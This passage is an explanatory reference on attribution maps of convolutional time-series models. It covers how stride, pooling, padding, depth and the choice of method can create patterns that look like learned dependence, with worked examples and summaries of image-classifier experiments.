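# Do attribution maps of convolutional time-series models show real dependence on the input, or effects of window size and depth?

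## What an attribution map measures and where a regular pattern can come from

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or the voltage of a heartbeat. A neural network that forecasts or classifies a series computes its output from the input values and many weights. Training adjusts these weights through repeated small corrections on example data. The network's output comes without an explanation, and an attribution map is an attempt to provide one. It gives each time step of the input a score for how much that step contributed to the output.

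Attribution maps of convolutional networks often show evenly spaced peaks. A peak every seven days in the map of a daily series might mean that the network has learned a weekly pattern, but it might also come from the spacing of the network's calculations. Most of the controlled evidence on such peaks comes from image classifiers, and one well-documented periodic map comes from a model of DNA, where positions along the molecule replace time steps. The small numerical examples below are calculations made for this reference unless a paper is named.

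### Convolution along a series

A convolution slides a short row of weights, the kernel, along the series. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values under them and adds up the products. For example, with the series 2, 3, 5, 5, 4, 1 and the kernel −1, 0, 1, the first window covers 2, 3, 5 and gives 5 − 2 = 3. The next three windows give 2, −1 and −4, so this kernel computes the change over two steps. A network learns its weights from data during training, and each layer applies many kernels to the same input.

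With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two steps at a time and yields only 3 and −1. Padding adds values, usually zeros, at the ends so that the output does not shrink. One zero on each side gives 3, 3, 2, −1, −4, −4, where the first and last numbers come from comparing a measurement with an added zero. Dilation spreads the kernel out, so at dilation 2, three weights cover steps 1, 3 and 5 and skip the steps between. Pooling replaces each small window with its maximum or mean.

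The network applies a simple nonlinear function between layers, most often a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, it turns 3, 2, −1, −4 into 3, 2, 0, 0. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum.

Forecasters commonly use causal convolutions, which cover only present and past values. *Seasonal and Quantum-inspired Models for Neutron Monitor Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the usual form, for a kernel of width k and dilation d:

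y(t) = Σ w(m) · x(t − d·m), with m running from 0 to k − 1

The next layer does the same to the outputs of this one, and so each layer widens the span of input steps that can affect a single unit. That span is the unit's receptive field. For layers with stride 1 its length is

R = 1 + Σ (k − 1) · d, summed over the layers

Three layers with kernels of width 3 and dilations 1, 2 and 4 have a receptive field of 1 + 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 15 steps. The sum has to include every convolution. The formula in the neutron-monitor paper has one term for each dilation, but its forecaster belongs to a family that typically has two convolutions at each dilation. With two, the receptive field in this example is 1 + 2 × 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 29 steps.

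In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) derive the receptive field formula for layers with strides, in which each layer's k − 1 is multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. A kernel of 3 with stride 2, followed by another kernel of 3, covers 1 + 2 + 2 × 2 = 7 steps. If the stride is wider than the kernel, no window covers some of the input steps. They derive the formula for one-dimensional signals and apply it to each dimension of an image separately, so it holds for both time series and images. Experimental findings from trained image models are less certain to apply to time series.

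The formula bounds only what passes through the convolutions. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) shows that if a layer computes those two numbers along the current series at prediction time, every step affects every output. On an artificial labelling task where the labels rarely switched, a network whose convolutions reached 9 of 4,096 positions scored 0.967. Perfect use of the whole sequence gives 0.976, and Tian's upper bound for using only 9 positions is 0.548. In the layer Tian used, a single distant step has about 0.00003 times the effect of the step at the output's own position. A map that treats steps one by one therefore shows almost nothing at distant steps, although their combined effect is as large as the direct one. Batch normalisation does not create this dependence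 after training, because it then uses stored averages.

### Path count

Steps inside the receptive field do not all have the same number of routes through the layers to the output. This number, the path count of a step, does not depend on the data. For example, a kernel of width 3 fits over six steps in four places: steps 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. If the network adds up the four results, step 1 enters the sum once, step 2 twice and step 3 three times, and the path counts for all six steps are 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1. With one zero of padding on each side, they become 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. With a stride of 2 over seven unpadded steps, they are 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, which alternate in the middle.

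Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, plotted such counts for VGG-19, an image classifier, by setting every weight to 1. Without padding, the counts decreased with distance from the centre over large parts of the image. When they widened the pooling windows from 2 to 3 and kept the stride at 2, the counts formed a checkerboard pattern.

Whether the number of routes from an input step to the output indicates sensitivity to that step depends on the weights. Moens, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi (2020) show in *¶ILCRO* that in untrained networks, the squared derivative of the output with respect to an input step, averaged over random starting weights, is proportional to the number of routes. This holds if all routes cross the same layers and the starting weights meet mild conditions. It can be checked by hand in the six-step example without the ReLU. The derivative is a single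 weight for step 1 and the sum of all three weights for step 3. If the weights are independent with mean zero, that sum has three times the variance.

The proof concerns an average over many networks. In any one network, the three weights may nearly cancel, and training can move them far from their initial values. In deep stacks, the counts approach a bell curve around the middle of the receptive field. This is consistent with *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017), which found that only a fraction of the field has appreciable influence.

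### How the common methods score a time step

A gradient map, also called a saliency map, consists of the derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F(x) is the output and xᵢ is the input value at step i. Each derivative measures how fast the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. Many plots show only its absolute value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) writes this derivative as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its ReLUs, which are 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The number of paths therefore enters every gradient map as the number of terms in this sum.

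Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the input value, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, which estimates that input's contribution to the output rather than the output's sensitivity to it. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that calculates future capital as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient for the second investment is about ten times as large. But if the first investment is 100,000 dollars and the second is 1,000, the first contributes 105,000 dollars to the result and the second 10,000.

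A derivative at one point can also miss an effect altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, though the input has plainly raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline x′, an input chosen to stand for the absence of a signal, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

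(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For their function with baseline 0, the average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores for all steps always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Occlusion replaces one step, or a block of steps, with a neutral value and records F(x) − F(x with the replacement), so it needs no derivatives. The result depends on the block size and on the neutral value, since zero may be an ordinary reading in one series and impossible in another.

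SHAP values come from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the steps in a set S are known. With n steps in all, the score of step i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other steps. This is the same as revealing the steps one at a time, noting how much the expected output moves when step i appears, and averaging over all possible orders. Ninety-six hourly inputs have 2⁹⁵ such sets for each step, so software has to sample. It also has to fill in the unknown steps, and common approximations draw them as if they were independent of the known ones. In a series they are not: the procedure can place one hour at 30 degrees between two hours at 5, an input unlike anything in the training data.

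For a linear model, all these scores except the plain gradient agree if they use the same baseline. For a nonlinear model, they can differ even when each is computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the entire score to the first number, because that number is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. The averaging over orders that underlies SHAP gives each number one half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what experiment could settle it.

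### Two meanings of "artefact"

People call a pattern in an attribution map an artefact in two senses. Some mean that the pattern misdescribes the model, as when the map peaks at a time step but a realistic change to that step hardly affects the output. Others mean that the map describes the model correctly, but the dependence it shows comes entirely from the network's architecture and not from the data. It helps to distinguish five sources of a pattern, which can be mixed in one map.

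Most readers of an attribution map hope to find learned dependence, meaning sensitivity to an input step that the model acquired from the data. For example, a demand-forecasting model has learned to depend on the value 24 hours back if training gave that value a large weight because demand at this hour yesterday helps predict demand now. Such a dependence may still not reflect a real relationship in the world, since a model can also learn accidental patterns in its training data.

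Architecture-imposed dependence comes from the network's layout and is present before training. If the middle of the input window has three times as many routes to the output as the ends, and training has not evened this out, a faulty reading in the middle will disturb the output more than one at the ends. An engineer who wants to know how the model reacts to faults needs that information, but the same map is not evidence that the middle of the window carries more information about the future.

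Alsallakh and colleagues found that zero padding, whose effects grew from layer to layer, made a traffic-light detector fail in one horizontal band of the picture. The detector gave a clearly visible light in that band a score of only 7 percent, but a high score when they shifted the scene up or down. They also found that uneven padding can affect the weights a network learns. At the customary picture size of 224 × 224, some widely used classifiers in effect apply padding only at the top and left of their down-sampling layers, and their trained kernels come out lopsided. Retraining at 225 × 225, where the padding falls evenly, removed most of the asymmetry.

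A method artefact disappears when someone changes the input by a realistic amount. Consider F(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its derivative swings between −9 and 11, yet raising x by 1 always raises F by between 0.98 and 1.02. A gradient map of many such inputs would be full of peaks that don't correspond to any sizeable effect. The ripples that strides leave in gradient maps may be a similar artefact. Class activation maps also add patterns, because they score the short, coarse series inside the network and stretch the result back to the length of the input. *CRITS* (Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes that this stretching introduces distortions.

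A regular pattern in the map can also come from the input itself, because several methods multiply by the input. Suppose a series has a weekly cycle, and a model forecasts tomorrow's value as the mean of the last 28 daily values. Every day has the same weight, 1/28, so the gradient map is flat. Gradient times input is the series divided by 28, so it shows the weekly cycle even though the model treats every day the same. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on these methods, describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model. With Integrated Gradients, the baseline determines how much of the cycle remains in the map. Using an average week as the baseline would remove most of it, while a baseline of zero would keep all of it.

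Image experiments show how convincing the result can look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the outline of a bird stayed visible in maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients after several blocks of the classifier had received random weights, but the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original map almost at once. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the models could learn. It trained cat-and-dog classifiers on pictures with a watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of classifiers did use the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer went with the class (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In the maps of five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 percent of the variation in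 the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been tied to the class in training explained at most 3 percent.

That is strong evidence against inferring learned dependence from a map by eye, but it does not prove that the scores were meaningless. Classifiers trained without watermarks also did somewhat worse when half the test pictures carried one (0.87 against 0.90), so part of their high scores may reflect a real reaction to an unfamiliar shape.

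The input's shape can also enter the map through the gradient itself, without multiplication. Suppose a model applies the kernel −1, 0, 1 to a smooth wave, then a ReLU, and sums the results. The gradient is zero within each steady rise or fall, positive at every crest and negative at every trough, so the map repeats with the wave. The map is correct in this case because the output is a sum of rises, which depends on the heights of the crests and the depths of the troughs.

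The remaining source is variation between training runs. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. When neighbouring steps carry nearly the same information, forecasters that rely on yesterday, the day before or an average of the two can be equally accurate and have different maps, all of them correct. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function the network computes, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, so if two runs give different maps for the same input and baseline, they have produced different functions. Methods that sample at random can give different maps even when the network stays fixed. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, since every run has the same layout and so shares any pattern the layout imposes.

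### Why a series is harder to check than a photograph

If an attribution map for a photo of a bird highlights the sky instead, a viewer can see that something is wrong. For a time series, there is seldom anything to compare the map with. Kuratomi and colleagues give the example of a piano and a violin playing the same note. People tell the sounds apart at once but could hardly point to the part of the recording that distinguishes them. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, add that even a specialist in the field cannot easily judge whether a map reflects the model's reasoning or the features that really distinguish the classes.

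Trying several methods does not remove the difficulty. *Don't get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of that study, compared nine methods on six time-series datasets. The methods often gave conflicting maps, and none was consistently best on the five quality measures. The image results also may not apply to time series. In the 2022 version, Integrated Gradients maps of time-series networks changed markedly when the weights were replaced with random ones, whereas the bird in the image experiment had stayed recognisable.

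Real series also have rhythms of their own, and their steps depend on one another. *WinTSR* (2024) shows maps for forecasts of electricity use and road traffic that peak at the latest hour and at the same hour one day earlier. The model was a transformer, which does not rely on sliding kernels. The paper concludes that yesterday's value at the same hour matters for the forecast. This is plausible, but both series follow a daily cycle, so the peak at 24 hours could also be a rhythm carried over from the input. Even if the effect is real, it may be indirect, with yesterday's value mattering only through the values that came after it. According to *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), some methods designed for time series cannot tell a direct effect from an indirect one.

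A pattern caused by a network's strides can have the same period as a real cycle in the data. With three layers of stride 2, the way the layers line up with the input repeats every eight steps. In hourly data, eight steps are a third of a day, the length of a work shift, so a map with a peak every eight hours could reflect either the strides or a real dependence on shifts.

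## Ripples from stride and pooling: experiments on image classifiers

A convolution with a stride greater than 1 can put a regular ripple into a gradient map even when the series has no rhythm. Max pooling also leaves a fine pattern, but it has a different cause and a different meaning. Simple arithmetic in one dimension explains both effects, but the experiments that measured them in full-sized networks used image classifiers. As before, worked examples without a named source were calculated for this reference.

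### How a stride makes the gradient repeat

Take one layer with kernel weights w(0) to w(k − 1) and stride s. Its output number t is

y(t) = Σ w(m) · x(s·t + m), with m running from 0 to k − 1

Suppose the model adds up these outputs. (Averaging them would only divide every derivative by the same number.) Step j enters y(t) through weight m if j = s·t + m, which means that m and j leave the same remainder when divided by s. Away from the ends of the series, the derivative is therefore

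∂F/∂x(j) = Σ w(m), over every m with the same remainder as j

With stride s, steps that lie s apart have the same remainder when divided by s, so the gradient repeats every s steps. For the kernel w = (1, 1, 1) and stride 2, counting steps from 0, every even step gets a gradient of w(0) + w(2) = 2 and every odd step gets w(1) = 1, so the map is 2, 1, 2, 1 for any input.

More layers add longer periods. Adding a second layer with the same kernel and stride, and no ReLU between the two, changes the map to 3, 2, 3, 1, which repeats every four steps. A third layer gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1, which repeats every eight.

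Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, described the same arithmetic in networks that generate images. These networks enlarge small arrays with a transposed convolution, in which each point adds a weighted copy of the kernel to a larger array. If the kernel length is not a multiple of the stride, the copies overlap unevenly. Generators produced the resulting checkerboard pattern even with random weights, and it disappeared when plain resizing followed by an ordinary convolution replaced the transposed convolution.

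Computing the gradient of a strided convolution also involves a transposed convolution, so the same patterns can appear in the gradient. Odena and colleagues show this with DeepDream, which repeatedly alters a picture along a network's gradient. The artefacts were severe when the picture stayed in one position relative to the network, and weaker when the program shifted it at each step. The pattern therefore follows the network's grid, regardless of what the picture contains.

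A kernel length that is a multiple of the stride gives each step the same number of routes, but it does not guarantee a flat map. With the kernel 1, −1 and stride 2, every step has one route and the map is 1, −1, 1, −1. Odena and colleagues found that generators with even overlap still often learned kernels that caused artefacts, though milder ones. A map can also be flat when the number of routes is uneven. With the kernel 1, 2, 1 and stride 2, steps with one route get 2 and steps with two routes get 1 + 1 = 2.

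Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, use a condition from signal processing. A linear layer avoids the pattern if and only if its kernel equals a box of s equal weights convolved with some other kernel. For example, the kernel 1, 2, 1 is the box 1, 1 convolved with itself. Ordinary training rarely produces kernels that meet this condition exactly, so they place a fixed box filter before each strided convolution. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, this raised the test accuracy of the classifier ResNet-18 from 0.812 to 0.862 and that of the deeper ResNet-101 from 0.852 to 0.863. They attribute the gains to removing artefacts from the training gradients. But the box also smooths the signal as it moves forward through the network, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

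In the extreme case, a kernel of width 1 with stride 2, the map is w, 0, w, 0, and changing the skipped steps cannot affect the layer's output. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, point out that the classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain such layers, which in two dimensions read only a quarter of the positions. These layers are shortcuts beside wider convolutions that read the skipped positions, so the network as a whole does not lose them.

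Their experiments also show how networks with similar layouts can respond alike to a pattern. They reconstructed animal pictures from the activations of an early layer of ResNet50, either by following the gradient or with an image generator. They then measured how similar the reconstructions' activations in a second network were to those of the originals. The gradient method scored higher than the generator in ResNet34, which has the same kind of downsampling as ResNet50 (a similarity of 0.974 against 0.954), but lower in VGG19, which uses max pooling (0.722 against 0.801).

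In a linear network, the stride ripple correctly describes how the output responds to input changes of any size. In the first example, raising an even step by 10 raises the output by 20, and raising an odd step by 10 raises it by 10. This is architecture-imposed dependence, although the layout fixes only the ripple's period. The weights determine its height, so training can strengthen or flatten the ripple. Odena and colleagues suspected that such uneven sensitivity makes it easier to fool a classifier by altering a few pixels, but did not test this.

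### Max pooling and near ties

In max pooling, the step with the largest value in each window gets a derivative of 1 and the others get 0. For a window with the values 5.0 and 4.9, the map is therefore 1, 0. Yet raising the second value by 1 raises the maximum by 0.9, although that step's score is 0. Lowering the first value by 1 lowers the maximum by only 0.1, because 4.9 is then the largest value. If readings in this series commonly vary by 1, the contrast between the two scores is an artefact of the method. If the values were 9 and 2, the same map would be correct for any change of less than 7 to a single value.

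Max pooling leaves a less regular pattern than a stride does. Each window has one non-zero score, but its position varies with the data because it depends on where the largest value falls. Odena and colleagues attribute the less organised part of the noise in DeepDream pictures to this. Average pooling with non-overlapping windows gives every step in a window an equal share, and its kernel is exactly the box that Kinoshita and Kiya's condition requires.

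SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the input, also affects the two patterns differently. With noise of standard deviation 1 added to the max-pooling inputs 5.0 and 4.9, the first is larger about 53 percent of the time, so the map changes from 1, 0 to about 0.53, 0.47. A linear strided layer has the same gradient for every input, so SmoothGrad doesn't change its 2, 1, 2, 1 pattern.

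### Where the high frequencies enter an image classifier

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine ripple attribution maps contain. They used the Fourier transform, which writes a map as a sum of waves, and averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency over 1,000 pictures. They then fitted a straight line to the resulting curve and measured its slope. A steep downward slope means the map has little fine detail, and a slope near zero means it has a lot. Maps from gradient methods had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that only alter the picture and record the output.

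They then traced the gradient back through each layer of ResNet50, from the prediction to the image. The gradient's high-frequency power jumped at the downsampling steps between the network's blocks and stayed about level within each block. An untrained ResNet50 had a similar profile, so the jumps do not depend on training. A version with average pooling instead of max pooling had clearly less high-frequency power.

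According to the main text, max pooling is the primary source of the ripples. But in the comparison network described in the appendix, average pooling replaced the strided convolutions as well as the max pooling. The ResNet50 result therefore cannot separate the effect of keeping only the largest value from the effect of skipping positions.

VGG16 allows a cleaner comparison because its convolutions have stride 1 and only the pooling layers shrink the image. The same jumps appeared there, and average pooling removed them. When Muzellec and colleagues set the max-pooling stride to 1, so that it no longer skipped positions, each layer added less high-frequency content. A stride of 4 added about as much as a stride of 2. The noise in VGG16 therefore comes largely from max pooling with a stride above 1. Training may reduce it slightly, since the untrained VGG16 had a little more high-frequency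 power than the trained one.

### Filtering the gradient

If the high frequencies are only noise, removing them should do no harm. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with the approximation

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

which predicts the output after a small change ε from the gradient ∇f(x). They removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient, lowering the cut-off from 224 (no filtering) to 5. Even the most heavily filtered gradient predicted the output almost as well as the original. Gradients consisting of zeros, random noise or the original values in shuffled order did much worse. They concluded that the high frequencies carry no information and can count as noise.

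That conclusion depends on how the input changes. Filtering a gradient that ripples 2, 1, 2, 1 gives 1.5 everywhere. If two neighbouring steps both rise by 1, the original and filtered gradients both correctly predict that the output rises by 3. If only the first step rises by 1, the output rises by 2, but the filtered gradient predicts 1.5. Changes that are smooth across neighbouring positions therefore cannot show whether a filter has removed real sensitivity.

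The proposed remedy, FORGrad, filters the gradient before an attribution method uses it. For each combination of network and method, it chooses the cut-off that gives the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 images. This score is the insertion score minus the deletion score. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in order of their attribution, and its score is high if the model's confidence rises early. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, and its score is low if confidence falls early.

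The table gives results for ResNet50 on a separate set of images, before and after filtering. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients that SmoothGrad averages. The last two columns come from a repeat in which random noise replaced the missing pixels.

| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Deletion with noise (lower is better) | Insertion with noise (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
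| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.27 → 0.37 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | 0.12 → 0.13 | 0.28 → 0.33 |

The best method without gradients was RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the results. It scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 pictures, compared with 48 seconds for filtered SmoothGrad. Filtering helped less in other networks. In a vision transformer, which has no max pooling, the gradient map's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but Integrated Gradients' score fell from 0.11 to 0.07.

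The gains are mostly in insertion. In the repeat with noise, filtering improved insertion for six of the seven gradient methods tested and made deletion slightly worse for five. A second measure, which correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, hardly changed.

### Replacing the strided layers

In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) removed the source of the ripple instead of filtering the map after the network had produced its gradient. They replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them, which shrinks the array by averaging neighbouring values. They trained each replacement to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced and left the rest of the network unchanged. The resulting network, called a bilinear surrogate, classified images almost as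 accurately as the original, with 73.12 percent accuracy against 73.29 for ResNet34 and 76.05 against 76.15 for ResNet50.

They computed most of their maps for hidden layers, where the checkerboard dominates. They measured noise as total variation, the summed differences between neighbouring scores. The surrogate lowered this noise by 12.6 percent on average for gradient maps and 8.6 percent for Integrated Gradients. A simpler method does not change the model and averages the gradient of each strided layer over four one-pixel shifts. It lowered the noise in gradient maps by 19.5 percent. In one dimension with stride 2, this method amounts to averaging neighbouring scores, which turns 2, 1, 2, 1 into 1.5 everywhere.

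The effect on faithfulness was mixed here too. With DeepLift, a method that compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, the surrogate scored 2.14 percent higher than the original on ImageNet for insertion, which is better, and 11.8 percent higher for deletion, which is worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions make some pixels count more than others in the original model, so it may really rely on fewer of them. The surrogate spreads its reliance more evenly.

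If so, the checkerboard correctly described the original network, and the smooth map describes a different one. Equal accuracy does not rule this out. Still, the surrogate solves the task almost as well without those strided layers, which suggests that the unevenness comes from the network's layout and that classifying the images does not require it.

### Do the scores reward smoothness?

Insertion could give smooth maps better scores whatever the model does, because a connected patch of a dog is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. Muzellec and colleagues checked for this bias with random maps, some with a single smooth blob and others with the blob's pixels scattered over the picture. Neither kind contains information about the model. The blobs had a faithfulness of −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, so smoothness alone does not produce a good score. Smoothness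 could still improve the score of a map that is already roughly right, but random maps cannot test this.

The same control shows that deleting scattered pixels damages a prediction more than deleting a patch, even if the pixels are random. Scattered random pixels had a deletion score of 0.138, almost as good as the real gradient map's 0.127, while the blobs scored 0.205. A worse deletion score after smoothing is therefore weak evidence that the smoothing removed real fine-grained sensitivity. The score may be worse only because the deleted pixels are now clustered in patches.

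*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) adds an independent comparison across networks. RISE, which produces smooth maps, scored well above Integrated Gradients on ResNet50 (0.568 against 0.397) and VGG16 (0.532 against 0.313), but below it on ConvNeXt (0.253 against 0.332) and a vision transformer (0.336 against 0.456). If the scores depended only on smoothness, RISE should have scored higher on every network. Møller and colleagues suggest that smooth masks suit some convolutional networks and may hinder explanations of networks that divide an image into patches.

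They also tried FORGrad and found smaller gains than its inventors had. The gradient map's score rose from 0.294 to 0.308, and that of Integrated Gradients rose from 0.374 to 0.407. Their caption lists the network as ResNet50, but the unfiltered scores match their averages over four networks, including the transformer. Averaging over networks that benefit less from filtering could partly explain the smaller gains.

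### The case for keeping the fine detail

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, dispute that the grain in a gradient map is noise. The output of a ReLU network can change sharply in response to small changes in the input, and this sensitivity may cause the grain. If so, a smoothed map explains a smoother substitute for the network.

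To test this, they trained convolutional networks that were identical except that some used rounded versions of the ReLU. They summarised each map by its expected frequency, the average frequency of the waves that make it up, which is higher for grainier maps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.390 with the standard ReLU and 0.202 with a rounded one, on the paper's scale. With the standard ReLU, SmoothGrad reduced it only to 0.286. Batch normalisation made maps considerably grainier. When the networks were trained until they stopped improving, those with rounded ReLUs were less accurate, which suggests that some of the sharp behaviour helps with the task.

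These experiments identify another source of fine detail, but they vary neither stride nor pooling, so they do not show that the ripples from stride and pooling are useful to the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measure the loss of faithfulness by how much a method changes the expected frequency of the plain gradient. By that measure, any smoothing counts as a loss, including smoothing that only evens out a near tie in max pooling and so better describes the effect of realistic input changes.

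The word "frequency" also has two meanings here. FORGrad removes rapid variation from one position to the next, while *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) considers how rapidly the output varies as the input values change. The paper proves that taking a gradient amplifies this second kind of variation, as it did with the small term 0.01 sin(1000x) earlier, and that averaging over altered inputs dampens it. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the two kinds of frequency occur together in trained networks when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated. The linear strided layer shows that the first can occur without the second, since its map alternates between 2 and 1 even though its output changes at a constant rate with every input value.

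Later methods have mostly refined the filtering. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) criticizes FORGrad for using one cut-off for all pictures and being able to suppress only high frequencies. It weights coarse and fine structure separately instead. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the path from baseline to input so that coarse structure appears first and fine detail last. *DAVE* (2026) applies a related kind of averaging to vision transformers. Cleaner maps from these methods do not show whether the suppressed detail reflected real sensitivity to the input.

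### From pictures to series

The stride formula applies unchanged to one-dimensional networks, but the effect is smaller. In images, the patterns along the two axes multiply, so a ratio of 2 to 1 along a series becomes 4 to 1. The formula fits series classifiers that shorten the input with strides and average the result over time. If later layers weight positions differently, as in a forecaster that uses only the last position, the ripple varies in height along the series and may be hard to recognise. Many causal forecasters use stride 1 throughout and have no stride ripple, although dilation can leave its own spacing in the map.

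The explanation of max pooling also applies to time-series models, but we can't estimate pooling's share of the noise in them from the ResNet50 and VGG16 figures. That share depends on how often values in a pooling window nearly tie, which will differ between a slowly changing temperature record and a sharp heartbeat signal.

Filtering is riskier for time series than for photographs because a single time step can matter a great deal, while a single pixel seldom does. Suppose a model forecasts the next value by continuing the latest change, so the forecast is 2 times today's value minus yesterday's. The gradient is −1 for yesterday and 2 for today. Averaging the two gives 0.5 for each, which wrongly implies that a higher value yesterday would raise the forecast. A filter strong enough to remove an eight-hour stride ripple from a map of hourly data would also remove any real dependence that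 repeats every eight hours or faster.

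## What depth does to a map: narrower influence and noisier gradients

Depth changes an attribution map even in a network without strides or pooling. It concentrates the output's sensitivity in the middle of the receptive field, and it can make the gradient change abruptly between inputs that are almost the same. Luo and colleagues analysed the first effect, and Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) analysed the second in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. Neither derivation covers trained weights, so they don't show how much of each effect survives training.

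### Why influence is greatest in the middle

Luo and colleagues begin with n layers of kernel width k and stride 1, without ReLUs and with every weight equal to 1. The derivative of one output with respect to an input step is then the step's path count. A route from the output back to the input takes one of the k kernel positions in each layer, and the sum of these n choices determines the step where it arrives. Counting routes is therefore like counting the ways to roll a given total with n dice, each numbered from 0 to k − 1. Many rolls give a middling total and only one gives the lowest. The variance of one such die is (k² − 1)/12, and the variances of independent dice add up, so the path counts have

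standard deviation = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

By the central limit theorem, their shape approaches a bell curve as n grows. The receptive field, 1 + n(k − 1), grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the width of the bell grows only with its square root. The part of the field with appreciable influence, called the effective receptive field, therefore becomes a smaller share of the whole as layers are added. Two networks with almost the same receptive field can differ a good deal:

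| | Three layers, kernel 8 | Ten layers, kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive field | 22 steps | 21 steps |
| Standard deviation of the path counts | 4.0 steps | 2.6 steps |
| Routes from the first step | 1 | 1 |
| Routes from a middle step | 48 | 8,953 |
| Share of all routes that start in the outer five steps at either end | 14% | 3% |

With random weights, the typical size of the derivative scales with the square root of the path count. A middle step's derivative is about 7 times as large as the first step's in the three-layer network, and about 95 times as large in the ten-layer one. The square root also widens the bell, to a standard deviation of about 5.6 steps in the three-layer network and 3.7 in the ten-layer one.

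The bell shape describes the size of the scores, not their signs. For example, four layers with the kernel 1, −1 give the map 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, whose signs alternate even though no layer has a stride. Luo and colleagues proved their result for positive weights, and for the variance when the weights are random. They left fixed negative weights to later work.

In their experiments with random image networks, the size of the effective field grew as the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. Its share of the full field shrank as the number of layers to the power −0.43, close to the predicted −0.5. ReLUs made the bell shape less regular, partly because a ReLU that is off at the output blocks every route. Downsampling and dilation widened the effective field. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, narrow it because a route that bypasses a layer does not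 move sideways there.

In a causal forecaster, the middle of the receptive field lies in the past. The ten-layer network above would read lags 0 to 20 and have more routes to the output from lag 10 than from any other lag. If the data are hourly, maps of untrained copies would on average be highest ten hours back, which a reader could easily mistake for a lag the network had learned.

### How training changes the effective field

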